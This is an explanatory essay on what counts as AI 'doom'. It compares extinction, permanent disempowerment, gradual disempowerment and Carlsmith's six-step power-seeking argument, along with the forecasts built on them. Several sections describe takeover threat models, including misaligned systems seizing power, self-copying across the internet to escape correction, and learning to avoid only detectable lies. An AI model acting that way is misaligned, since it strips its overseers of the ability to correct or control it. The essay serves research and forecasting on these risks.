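### Whether the survivors' future is a catastrophe

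The simplest objection is that Bostrom's term goes against the everyday meaning of "existential". One critic of Nesov's argument pointed out that a war is existential for a country if it may destroy it, and that calling a war existential because it may slow the country's growth would seem dishonest. The critic thought that most people now use "existential risk" for something much closer to extinction, whatever Bostrom intended. Nesov answered that "extinction" already means the death of everyone, and that a separate term is useful because it reminds people that the distant future is also at stake.

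This disagreement is about words, since both sides could adopt a phrase such as "permanent loss of potential" without changing any forecast or preference. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint and says a different term would ideally have been chosen, but keeps "existential" for continuity.

The same critic also argued that losing galaxies nobody owns is nothing like the violent death of everyone alive. This objection is about values, so a new name would not resolve it. The critic said that most people judge the future against their present lives and worry far more about losing what they have than about missing an improvement. Another commenter suggested that the meanings had diverged because the people who first worked on existential risk cared unusually strongly about the distant future, while many who joined the discussion after ChatGPT appeared care about it less.

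Nesov replied that humanity does have a claim on the galaxies, since no other intelligent species is known and nothing forces us to give them up. Others doubted that humans would ever get there, because debris in orbit could block access to space, people could decide that travel between galaxies was too expensive, or a different disaster could strike first. These factual doubts reduce the expected loss, though perhaps by less than they seem to. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 1% chance of reaching four billion galaxies is still worth 40 million galaxies in expectation.

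### Whether AI counts as humanity's future

Bostrom's definition concerns threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which may include AI systems built on Earth. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Bostrom and Ord explaining their wording. Bostrom wrote that the end of *Homo sapiens* as a biological species need not be a catastrophe if our descendants had simply changed too much to belong to it. Ord wrote that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. Greaves also thinks that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter.

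If AI systems count as life from Earth, the solar-system outcome may not be a catastrophe, because that life would still spread to billions of galaxies, with humans as a small part of it. One commenter argued that systems willing to spare the solar system would have partly humane values and would probably do broadly good things with the rest of the universe. Another thought AI systems would probably look after the universe better than people would. Nesov's argument weakens the first commenter's claim, because sparing the solar system would take so few resources that it would be little evidence of what the systems do elsewhere.

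This dispute depends mostly on values, though at first it looks like one about the word "humanity". Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that what we take humanity to mean depends on what we value about humans. Similarly, the commenter who expected AI systems to do good things guessed that most people who accept the solar-system outcome would call it doom if the AI systems turned everything else into paperclips, a stock example of a worthless goal. If so, those people have been assuming that the AI systems would do something worthwhile. Ord says it could be an existential catastrophe if people deliberately replaced themselves with machines incapable of feeling. Greaves adds that even AI systems without feelings could make the future good if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

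Someone could also give a higher probability to human extinction than to existential catastrophe if they thought it likely that every human would die and worthy AI successors would flourish. Humans would then be extinct, but Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe might not be met. People generally assume that existential catastrophe is at least as probable as extinction because they count extinction as one form of it.

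### Very large losses that leave a good future

Another reply accepts that the galaxies have value but denies that losing most of them must be catastrophic. One commenter noted that a future with only 1% of humanity's potential could still be astonishingly good, and so counts only losses above about 99.999% as existential catastrophes. This threshold is also a value judgment, because it depends on how good a future must be to be good enough.

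By that threshold, the solar-system outcome is still an existential catastrophe if value is proportional to the number of galaxies, an assumption that many people reject. The table shows how many of the four billion galaxies humans would have to keep to avoid an existential catastrophe.

| Loss that counts as a catastrophe | Galaxies humans must keep |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 2 billion |
| More than 90% | 400 million |
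| More than 99.999% | 40,000 |

A single solar system falls far short of all three. Anyone who wants to exclude it must either deny that value grows in this way or stop measuring the loss as a percentage.

The commenter who uses the 99.999% threshold also suggested an absolute measure. It would count a future as extremely poor if its total value were no more than a thousand times that of the happiest billion human lives in 2024, or about a trillion very happy lives. Ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred equally happy years, would reach that total in 10,000 years:

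10 billion × (10,000 ÷ 100) = 1 trillion

The solar system could support them for far longer than that, so by this measure the outcome would not be a catastrophe.

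## Disempowerment that people survive

People living comfortably but confined to one solar system would be an example of permanent disempowerment. A forecaster can define this outcome without deciding the value of the galaxies that humanity could no longer reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as separate from both extinction and the collapse of civilization. The paper defines it as humanity losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, with no realistic way to get it back.

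People have meaningful influence as long as their institutions let them set important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates, even if they don't supervise every machine. A country that hands its power grid to an AI system, but could replace that system next year, has delegated the work without losing this influence.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". *Domination* means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means people can no longer build good lives, for example because they cannot get food, shelter or company. *Disenfranchisement* means humans as a species no longer influence how civilization develops. Humanity could be completely disenfranchised while everyone's daily life improved. According to Bales, much of the discussion of AI takeover is about disenfranchisement.

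Some researchers use "disempowerment" for something much smaller. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures "situational disempowerment" in single chats with AI assistants, where a person may come away with a distorted picture of the world or act against their own values. How often such chats occur is not an estimate of the probability that humanity loses control of its future.

### When it would count as having happened

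In a sudden takeover, AI systems actively seize power, so forecasters would probably agree on roughly when it happened. They may still disagree about whether the systems could ever lose that power.

People could also lose control slowly, without a single decisive event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do the work better, firms and governments that replace people gain an advantage over those that don't, and institutions have less reason to look after people. States that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes already tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

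Losses in one area also make the others harder to defend. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money lobbying for laws that let them replace more. If governments respond by paying everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. All of this can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, *relative disempowerment*, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In the more extreme one, *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. A forecast that counts deaths could include only the absolute kind. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative kind as an "enormous loss of human potential".

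It is hard to say when disempowerment would be complete. Labour's share of the American economy, for example, has stayed near 60% for over a century, and it is unclear whether a fall to 30%, or to 5%, would mean that humans were disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they leave the critical thresholds as an open research question.

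Better measurements would solve only part of the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a description of society at one moment cannot establish that a loss of influence is permanent, since two societies in which people have equally little influence may have very different chances of recovering it. Suppose human labour became almost worthless in 2070, but voters could still have reversed course until the government finished automating the police and the army in 2095. If forecasters were asked whether disempowerment would happen by 2080, one who dates it from the loss of influence would count this case, while one who dates it from when the loss becomes irreversible would not.

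*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route, which it calls "accumulative" risk. Smaller harms build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. A "decisive" risk, by contrast, is an abrupt catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligence. The paper's example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, combines harms that might each be survivable alone. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

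An accumulative catastrophe is easier to date than gradual disempowerment because the collapse is a distinct event. The critical threshold comes before the collapse, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting it to other work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, institutions keep running, perhaps very efficiently, but no longer for people. In Kasirzadeh's scenario they break down, and there may be no human or AI in charge afterwards, so an accumulative collapse could be an existential catastrophe without being an AI takeover.

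Some classifications combine accumulative loss of control with gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual or accumulative loss of control" in Kasirzadeh's terms, but illustrates it with a scenario of gradual disempowerment in which displaced workers can no longer afford to live. Readers could infer little from a probability for that combined category about how likely AI systems are to end up in power.

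Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for imagining a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that slows or reverses the process, such as protest movements or a sudden change in public attitudes. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that competition removes those who hold back, and that states with AI-run security forces could prevent protests before they start. But this second point applies only once such forces exist, and Jedlička expects conflict to begin much earlier, when people merely anticipate powerful AI. The objection is a good reason to lower the probability of reaching a point of no return, but not to think that people could recover after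 passing one.

### Between eutopia and extinction

In *Levels of Doom* (June 2025), Vladimir Nesov proposed a three-level scale with extinction at the bottom, disempowerment in the middle and *eutopia* at the top. Eutopia is a future in which people have the resources and freedom to become as capable as the most powerful AI systems if they choose to, with no hard ceiling on how much they matter in the long run. A world where AI systems let some people grow more powerful, but only in ornamental roles, would still count as disempowerment.

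Nesov complains that people seldom treat the middle level as a separate outcome. They assume either that disempowerment implies extinction or that life under it would be good. The first view appears in the abstract of the philosopher Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, which refers to "the permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction". As for the second, Nesov notes that many people "currently feel both disempowered and OK", and so see little difference between the middle level and the top.

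The confusion affects arguments as well as numbers. When someone argues that AI will cause extinction, a critic may reply that AI systems would probably care enough about humans to keep them alive. Nesov thinks many of the original arguments would still show that humans lose power, so the reply doesn't answer anyone who also minds disempowerment. The confusion can also weaken calls for eutopia, because listeners who expect a pleasant disempowerment may think it nearly as good and much more likely, and see no reason to aim for more.

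*Varieties of Doom*, an essay on LessWrong, divides the subject more finely, into seven layers. The outermost is the dejection people might feel if machines became better company than other humans. Inner layers include losing the immortality people had hoped for and being exterminated by a successor species. Its author used to give a P(doom) of 12% in private, but felt the number did not correspond to any specific belief.

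### From a space station to light-touch rule

In a December 2025 poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good as effectively as possible, readers chose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The eleven scenarios ranged from a catastrophe of suffering to a world where everybody gains but inequality grows. The table shows six from between those extremes, in the poll's order, and compares the two main definitions of doom.

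| Scenario | Does a death count include it? | Do AI systems end up in power? |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps about 1,000 people in a space station forever | Yes, as extinction | Yes |
| AI shelters about 1,000 people in a bunker, and humans later repopulate Earth | Yes, as extinction | Yes, at least beyond Earth |
| About 10% of people die and AI takes control | Borderline global catastrophe | Yes |
| About 10% of people die and AI does not take control | Borderline global catastrophe | No |
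| AI takes control without bloodshed and runs a surveillance state, while welfare rises rapidly | No | Yes |
| AI takes control without bloodshed and rules with a light touch, while welfare rises rapidly | No | Yes |

In the space station case, about one person in eight million survives. Under many forecasting questions, fewer than 5,000 survivors counts as extinction, so this case would qualify. The bunker case would too, even though humans eventually get the Earth back. Most people would call either case doom because of the deaths alone, so neither reveals much about disempowerment.

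The surveillance state is a better test because nobody dies. AI systems watch people to stop them from building a rival AI or expanding into space, but human welfare rises rapidly. In Bales's terms, this is disenfranchisement with active domination, perhaps with little incapacitation.

Under light-touch rule, AI systems enforce the same two bans but otherwise leave people alone. Bales suggests this is plausible because an AI system trying to remove any threat from humans might only have to keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can have it at some levels and lack it at others. By that definition, someone living under light-touch rule could still control their work, friendships and meals,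 even though humanity would have lost control of what it eventually becomes.

Light-touch rule leaves people freer in daily life than a surveillance state does, but gives humanity no more say over its future. Someone who calls the surveillance state doom but finds light-touch rule acceptable is therefore objecting to the surveillance, and doesn't consider disempowerment alone to be doom.

A commenter on *Levels of Doom* recalled a scenario from another poll in which everyone now alive lives happily and dies of old age, but no more children are born. Humans would become extinct without anyone dying early. A person could therefore consistently call this outcome doom but consider light-touch AI rule fine, or the reverse.

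Of the 21 people who answered the Effective Altruism Forum's question about the definition of doom, about 80% (roughly 17) did not count disempowerment as doom. Twelve people estimated the chance of mass death if somebody builds AGI, with a median of 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass death was also 15%, but only five to seven people answered that question. All the respondents were readers who chose to take part, and a few had probably come from LessWrong. Even for a random sample of 21, the margin of error around 80% would run from about 60% to 92%. The poll is evidence that informed people disagree about what "doom" means, but it is very weak evidence of how many hold each view.

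Someone who agreed with both medians could report a P(doom) of 15% or 30%, depending on whether they counted bloodless disempowerment as doom. The difference is much larger for some people, including one participant who put bloodless disempowerment at 60% and mass death far lower. That participant said this was why a person's definition mattered so much.

The poll also gave everyone a single scale, which ranked a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity but leaves humans in charge as worse than a bloodless surveillance state. Respondents who considered the surveillance state doom, but not the recoverable disaster, could say so only in a comment.

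### Whether well-treated subjects of AI are doomed

One argument that people living under a benevolent AI ruler would still be disempowered comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree whenever somebody has arbitrary power over them. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that the power to interfere is enough, even if nobody ever uses it. For example, a slave is unfree even if the master never gives an order. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's version of this view to a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler. Such a ruler would still dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to contest its decisions, and they would find it difficult to contest a ruler that far outperformed them.

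This argument may also apply to eutopia. Nesov assumes that any future for humanity will be under superintelligent governance of some kind, even if people fully succeed in aligning AI. If every such system would have arbitrary power over people, then eutopia involves domination too, and domination can't be what makes the middle level worse. A republican could answer that people would be free under a system they could actually correct or replace. The dispute would then be about whether anyone can build such a system.

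The argument from lost options avoids this difficulty because it compares what people could do under AI rule with what they could have done otherwise. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that a small share of resources would limit how capable people could become and, in the very distant future, how long they could last. Nesov also thinks that wanting superintelligence soon is a poor reason to accept disempowerment, because people who waited and created it safely in 1,000 years might keep far more than AI systems would grant them within ten years. Disempowered people would also be unable to change the AI rulers' policy if it turned out badly.

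*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns of people who would not want their options back. In its scenario, an AGI takes over the tiring work of deciding what to eat, whom to date and how to vote, and people become "happy slaves" whose lives lose any coherent meaning. This is a serious objection to some kinds of comfortable dependence, but a weaker one to light-touch rule, under which people would still make such decisions themselves.

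The opposing argument is that AI rule would leave most people far better off than they are now if it ended poverty, disease and ageing. Few individuals today noticeably influence the course of civilization, and many live under governments they cannot vote out. Bales leaves open whether disempowerment is always undesirable, and notes that a cruel dictator losing control differs from a democracy losing it.

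One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum poll counted light-touch rule by AI as doom, because it would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future, but also argued that a disempowered humanity would probably get help with poverty, factory farming and ageing. This participant answered that developing AGI becomes unacceptable only when P(doom) reaches 80%, assuming that most of this would be fairly mild disempowerment. The median answer was 1%. The gap is hard to interpret without knowing what each person meant by doom.

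Comparisons with present-day governments tend to hide a weakness in the welfare argument. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst regimes in history depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Rulers that need no human workers or soldiers would not face this limit, so their subjects would be well off only as long as the rulers wanted them to be.

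### Whether the survivors would last

Some people reject the middle level because they think it would not last. A commenter on the poll argued that the survivable scenarios are unstable, and that those who are powerless, useless and in the way of the powerful end up dead. *Varieties of Doom* describes a similar attitude on LessWrong, where many expect either heaven or hell and regard anything else as a brief stage before one of them.

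Competition for resources is the usual explanation for why disempowered humans might not survive. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* called survival without power a very fragile equilibrium, because humans would die out, quickly or slowly, if AI systems valued them slightly less than other uses of the same resources, and would get a real share of power if AI systems valued them slightly more. Another commenter pointed out that machinery built to capture the sun's energy would by default interfere with life on Earth, so AI systems would have to sacrifice something to avoid killing people.

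Nesov again replies that AI systems would give up almost nothing by sparing humans. Nesov acknowledges that this argument assumes the systems care about humans at least a little and can stop that concern from fading in their successors. If either assumption fails, the commenters are right. Nesov thinks the danger is greatest during the transition, before AI systems have an overwhelming advantage.

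Powerlessness need not end in extinction, as the horse shows. According to *Varieties of Doom*, the United States had about 26.5 million horses around 1920 and 6.7 million in 2023, so a quarter of the peak population remains a century after cars and tractors replaced them. Horses are a loose analogy at best, because their owners still enjoy riding them. But if a human population fell by three quarters at a steady rate over the same 103 years, the loss in each five-year period would be

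1 − 0.25^(5/103) ≈ 6.5%

That is below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, and low birth rates could account for all of it without a single killing.

Humanity could also survive even if everyone now alive dies. Nesov accepts that an especially stingy superintelligence might let everyone die and recreate humans later from genetic data and internet archives. This outcome counts as disempowerment on a scale that measures only whether humanity has a future, although everyone alive at the time would die.

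If the middle level does end in extinction, the outcome a forecast counts depends on its time horizon. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He puts 40 percentage points of this on humanity ceding control between 2030 and 2040 and the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. Those 40 points would count only towards disempowerment on a question that closes in 2040, but towards both disempowerment and extinction on one that closes in 2050.

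## Partial and reversed losses of control

People could lose control of AI systems in one country, or for a few months, and then regain it. Most estimates of doom leave out such episodes, however much harm they do, and readers seldom learn how likely the forecaster thinks they are. Readers can work this out from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) wrote for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, because he split his estimate into six steps and gave a probability for each.

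### Where limited failures drop out

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each probability in the table's middle column assumes that all the earlier steps have come true. The right-hand column gives the product of the probabilities up to that step.

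| Step, by 2070 | Probability given earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
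| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Limited and reversed losses of control drop out at the fifth step. Once misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, there is still a 60% chance that they never permanently disempower nearly everyone:

13.5% × 0.6 ≈ 8.1%

By these numbers, a very costly failure that stops short of total disempowerment is more likely than the existential catastrophe in the headline.

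A trillion dollars is somewhat more than Carlsmith's figure for the cost of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and about a sixteenth of an estimate he cites for Covid-19's cost to the United States. The fourth step sets no upper limit on damage. If AI systems killed a fifth of humanity before people shut them down, the event would count as a global catastrophe in a forecasting tournament with a 10% death threshold, but it would stay within the 8.1% in the six-step argument.

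Some of the failures in the 8.1% might never be corrected. AI systems might make so many copies of themselves that people could remove them only by shutting down the internet, or they might control weapons that would make fighting them too destructive. People might then share power with them indefinitely. Carlsmith does not analyse such arrangements in depth, but he thinks the situation would already be dire. He also doubts that it would be stable, since the systems would have reasons and opportunities to gain more power.

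The sixth step lowers Carlsmith's estimate very little. He uses Ord's definition of existential catastrophe and thinks total disempowerment would almost certainly meet it, though he admits he hasn't thought about this step very much. The 5.1% therefore includes worlds in which people survive under AI rule, but he doesn't estimate their share of the total. It excludes futures in which people knowingly choose to share power with AI. It also excludes gradual disempowerment in which every AI system does what its owner asks, because no misaligned system is seeking power.

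An appendix to the report shortens the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This version goes straight from misaligned systems that look attractive to deploy to disempowerment on an existential scale. It has no separate step for the limited failures, so readers cannot work out their 8.1% probability from it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the steps. Suppose the new total was exactly 10%. If only the fifth step had changed, it would have had to rise from 40% to 78%, and the chance of a trillion-dollar failure that stops short of disempowering humanity would have fallen to about 3%. If only the first four steps had changed, that chance would have risen to about 16%. The new total is consistent with either change. These figures are imprecise, since his low and high guesses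 for the original steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

### Whether people would regain control

Carlsmith calls it "correction" when people notice an AI system seeking power and stop it. Correction is easy if a laboratory catches a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but much harder if the system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Serious failures might also lead to product recalls, new laws and treaties, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power.

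He gives several reasons this might not be enough. Developers may fix the behaviour without fixing the goal behind it. If they penalize a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows. And a few reckless developers might carry on after everyone else understood the risk.

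Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted the 65% for trillion-dollar failures but halved the probability of the next step to 20%. He expected rival AI systems and armed states to keep a misaligned system in check, as competition now restrains large companies and hostile governments. Governments could also cut off its chip supply or bomb its data centres.

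In comments on the review, Carlsmith answered that no single AI system needs to win. No single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans as a group. Competing AI systems could hold one another in check and still exclude people from power. He also rejected the assumption that people would correct every power grab short of a takeover. A system that escaped onto the internet and quietly made money might become one of the many problems the world lives with. If so, a loss of control could be both partial and permanent, and his fifth step would not count it because it did not extend to nearly all of humanity.

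Aschenbrenner also cut the last step from 95% to 50%, for two reasons. First, he argued that people would fight hardest against systems with terrible goals, so the ones they failed to stop would probably be only slightly misaligned, such as a system that maximizes economic output and neglects opera. Second, he thought AI systems might have better values than people do, since evolution was a crude process too and still produced human morality. Carlsmith replied that in most of these scenarios people would have wanted to stop the takeover and failed. He also doubted that economic output would remain a good guide to human welfare once a powerful system was maximizing it.

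Aschenbrenner's numbers are not exactly comparable to the original ones, because he mostly counted only catastrophic disempowerment at the fifth step. His remaining 80% may therefore include some mild takeovers that nobody reversed, as well as failures that people corrected.

Some other reviewers thought the original estimate was too high, and others thought it was too low. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the questions to a group of superforecasters. For some of these people, the table shows the product of their answers. Tarsney is a philosopher and Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster.

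| Forecaster | Failure costing over $1 trillion | It stops short of total disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 13.5% | 8.1% | 5.1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 5.2% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 8.8% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 47% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Superforecasters | 10.4% | 9.9% | 0.2% |

Kokotajlo's own overall figure was 65% and the superforecasters' was 1%, both higher than the product of their estimates for each step. Kokotajlo worried that splitting an argument into many stages makes the total too low. For a group, the product of the combined estimates for each step need not equal the combined overall estimate.

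Even so, the superforecasters' answers imply nearly the same chance of a trillion-dollar failure as the original estimates, although their overall figure was 1% rather than 5%. They were much more confident that people would contain such a failure, giving only 5% at the fifth step, and they gave just 40% at the last step. A reader who saw only the overall figures might conclude that the superforecasters expected AI to cause far less trouble.

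### When living under AI rule counts as survival

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If extremely powerful systems are built, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals. Doom requires all four safeguards to fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failing, each conditional on the earlier failures.

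If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With a 10% chance for each, it is about 66%, and with a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90% assumption unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who is 80% sure that science or a ban will stop powerful AI would need to be at least 75% sure that one of the other two safeguards will work to put the risk at 5% or lower.

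They define the destruction of humanity as any of three outcomes over a period of a few thousand years: extinction; near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years; or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude "mere loss of control", in which AI systems rule politically but leave people considerable freedom in their personal lives. Permanent light-touch rule by AI would therefore count as survival under this definition, but it would almost certainly count as an existential catastrophe under the six-step argument if misaligned systems had seized power.

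Cappelen and colleagues say that the choice of terms makes no substantive difference to their arguments, although a stricter notion of doom makes it less probable. The effect on the number could be large. Take the case in which each safeguard has a 50% chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in half the worlds where the systems' goals save humanity, the systems rule anyway. The last safeguard would not remove them, because it targets only systems that want to destroy humanity. Counting their rule as doom would add another 6.25%, and the total would double:

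0.0625 + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 12.5%

Reversed losses of control also count as survival and can help bring it about. Cappelen and colleagues think that a serious accident could persuade the world to ban dangerous research, and they propose "accident leveraging", or working to make such a ban more likely after an accident. They add that readers who care about catastrophes with millions of deaths can replace P(doom) with "P(gloom)" throughout. But the same four safeguards cannot simply be reused to estimate P(gloom), because if an accident killed five million people and led to a ban that saved everyone else, the catastrophe would have happened even though humanity survived.

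In a published comment, the philosopher Vredenburgh objects that the definition leaves out wellbeing. If AI systems competed with humans for resources, everyone might survive with some autonomy and still lead lives so poor that the outcome was as bad as extinction. She thinks this outcome would be easy to add to the model.

Her other, more serious objection draws on Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk. Scientific limits on AI would not prevent a slow build-up of harms, because weaker systems could do the damage if enough institutions relied on them. There might also be no accident beforehand to prompt stricter rules. Vredenburgh compares society to a banking system whose reserves shrink for decades. Banks that run short can borrow from one another, so no failure prompts stricter rules until the whole system is fragile. She recommends stress tests like those that central banks use. She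 also points out that a government hoping for an accident would need one bad enough to bring about a ban but not bad enough to destroy humanity. Deliberately allowing such an accident may also be wrong, she argues, because it uses the victims as a means.

### How long permanent disempowerment must last

David Thorstad, another philosopher who reviewed the six-step argument, gave the fifth step a probability of 0.5% and was sceptical that disempowerment would be permanent. Several versions of the argument require it to be permanent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the last two steps as claims that misaligned power-seeking will lead to permanent human disempowerment, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

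Nobody could confirm by 2070 that disempowerment was permanent, because people might still overthrow the AI systems later. Carlsmith accepts that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market and sets no minimum length for the disempowerment.

A fixed period would be clearer, but the choice of period could decide the answer. If people had a constant 5% chance of regaining power in each century, the chance that they were still powerless at the end would be:

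after 1,000 years: 0.95^10 ≈ 60%

after 5,000 years: 0.95^50 ≈ 8%

A forecaster could instead call disempowerment permanent if recovery seems unlikely enough at the deadline, for example if its chance is below 1%. The question could then be answered in 2070, but the people best placed to judge might be living under the AI systems, with no independent press or courts. They might also misjudge the chance, like the subjects in Greaves's example who still hope to overthrow a dictatorship that nobody can remove.

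"Irreversible" and "permanent" have slightly different meanings, though writers often use them interchangeably. Disempowerment would be permanent but reversible if people could take power back but were too comfortable ever to try. If they had no means of resisting but the AI systems broke down after 300 years, it would have been irreversible by human effort but not permanent. Forecasters should ask about irreversibility if they care about people's ability to change course, and about permanence if they care about the whole future.

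A collapse followed by rebuilding is especially hard to classify. The table applies three of the schemes to the same hypothetical events, all of which are assumed to begin before 2070. In the first four events, the AI systems eventually lose their power.

| Event | Tournament with a 10% death threshold | Six-step argument | *AI Survival Stories* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems do $2 trillion of damage, few people die, and humans shut them down | Not counted | Trillion-dollar failure only | Survival |
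| 20% of people die in a year, and humans regain control after ten years | Global catastrophe | Trillion-dollar failure only | Survival |
| 90% of people die in a year, and survivors rebuild within 500 years | Global catastrophe | Trillion-dollar failure only | Survival |
| 90% of people die in a year, and the population takes 5,000 years to recover | Global catastrophe | Trillion-dollar failure only | Destruction |
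| Misaligned AI systems seize power without bloodshed and rule lightly for ever | Not counted | Almost certainly existential catastrophe | Survival |

The third and fourth events initially kill the same number of people, and both end in recovery. Only the length of the recovery determines whether the outcome counts as survival or destruction. In the six-step argument, both events fall into the same category as a costly hacking spree that kills almost nobody.

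### What a warning shot would do to later risk

Forecasters can ask questions about short losses of control much more easily, since judges could settle them within a few years. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) wrote several such questions for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Many of the events are "warning shots", failures that reveal a danger while people can still respond.

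One question is whether "administrative disempowerment" will happen by 2030. Any one of these events in a single country would be enough:

| What AI systems do | People or assets affected | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze financial assets | 1% of the population or assets worth 0.5% of GDP | More than a year |
| Keep citizens from voting | 5% of those of voting age | One national election |
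| Restrict movement | More than 3% of residents | Three months |
| Limit internet access | More than 10% of the population | Three months |
| Legally restrict access to certain housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens | One year |

The answer would still be yes if life returned to normal afterwards. The eight superforecasters who rated the question gave it an average chance of 16%, compared with 0.25% for extinction through AI by 2100. Even if the whole 0.25% came from such episodes, the chance of an episode without extinction would be more than 15%. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* was lower, at 7.9%, but came from only 16 users.

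McCaslin and colleagues also asked how much each event would change the risk of extinction. A ratio of 2 means the event would double the forecaster's estimate.

| Warning shot | Superforecasters' ratio | Experts' ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| After a costly incident by 2030, developers or experts conclude that a leading lab's system behaved deceptively | 3.2 | 1.1 |
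| Developers try to shut down an expensive system by 2050 because it sought power | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| AI kills over a million people by 2050, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk | 23.2 | Not asked |

The experts already put extinction at about 17%, so a ratio of 1.9 takes them to roughly 32%. The superforecasters' 13.4 is harder to use. A single person who gave the event a 16% chance could not consistently multiply their estimate by more than about six:

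1 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 6

If a person's ratio were higher, the worlds in which the event happens would account for more extinction risk than that person's total estimate. An average of several people's ratios can exceed this limit, because people who think the event is unlikely can give very high ratios without contradicting themselves. The question also looked informative in large part because of one person's strong opinion. It would be a mistake to multiply 0.25% by 13.4 and report a risk of 3.4% as the group's view.

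A warning shot can affect a forecast in two ways. It is evidence that AI systems are dangerous and hard to control, which raises the estimate, but it may also lead people, including governments, to take precautions, which lowers it. The ratio combines both effects, so a ratio above one does not show that the warning itself makes people less safe. The experts' answers about power-seeking are consistent with this. Their estimate would fall to about 0.6 times its original level if no such warning came by 2050, presumably because they would take its absence as a good sign.

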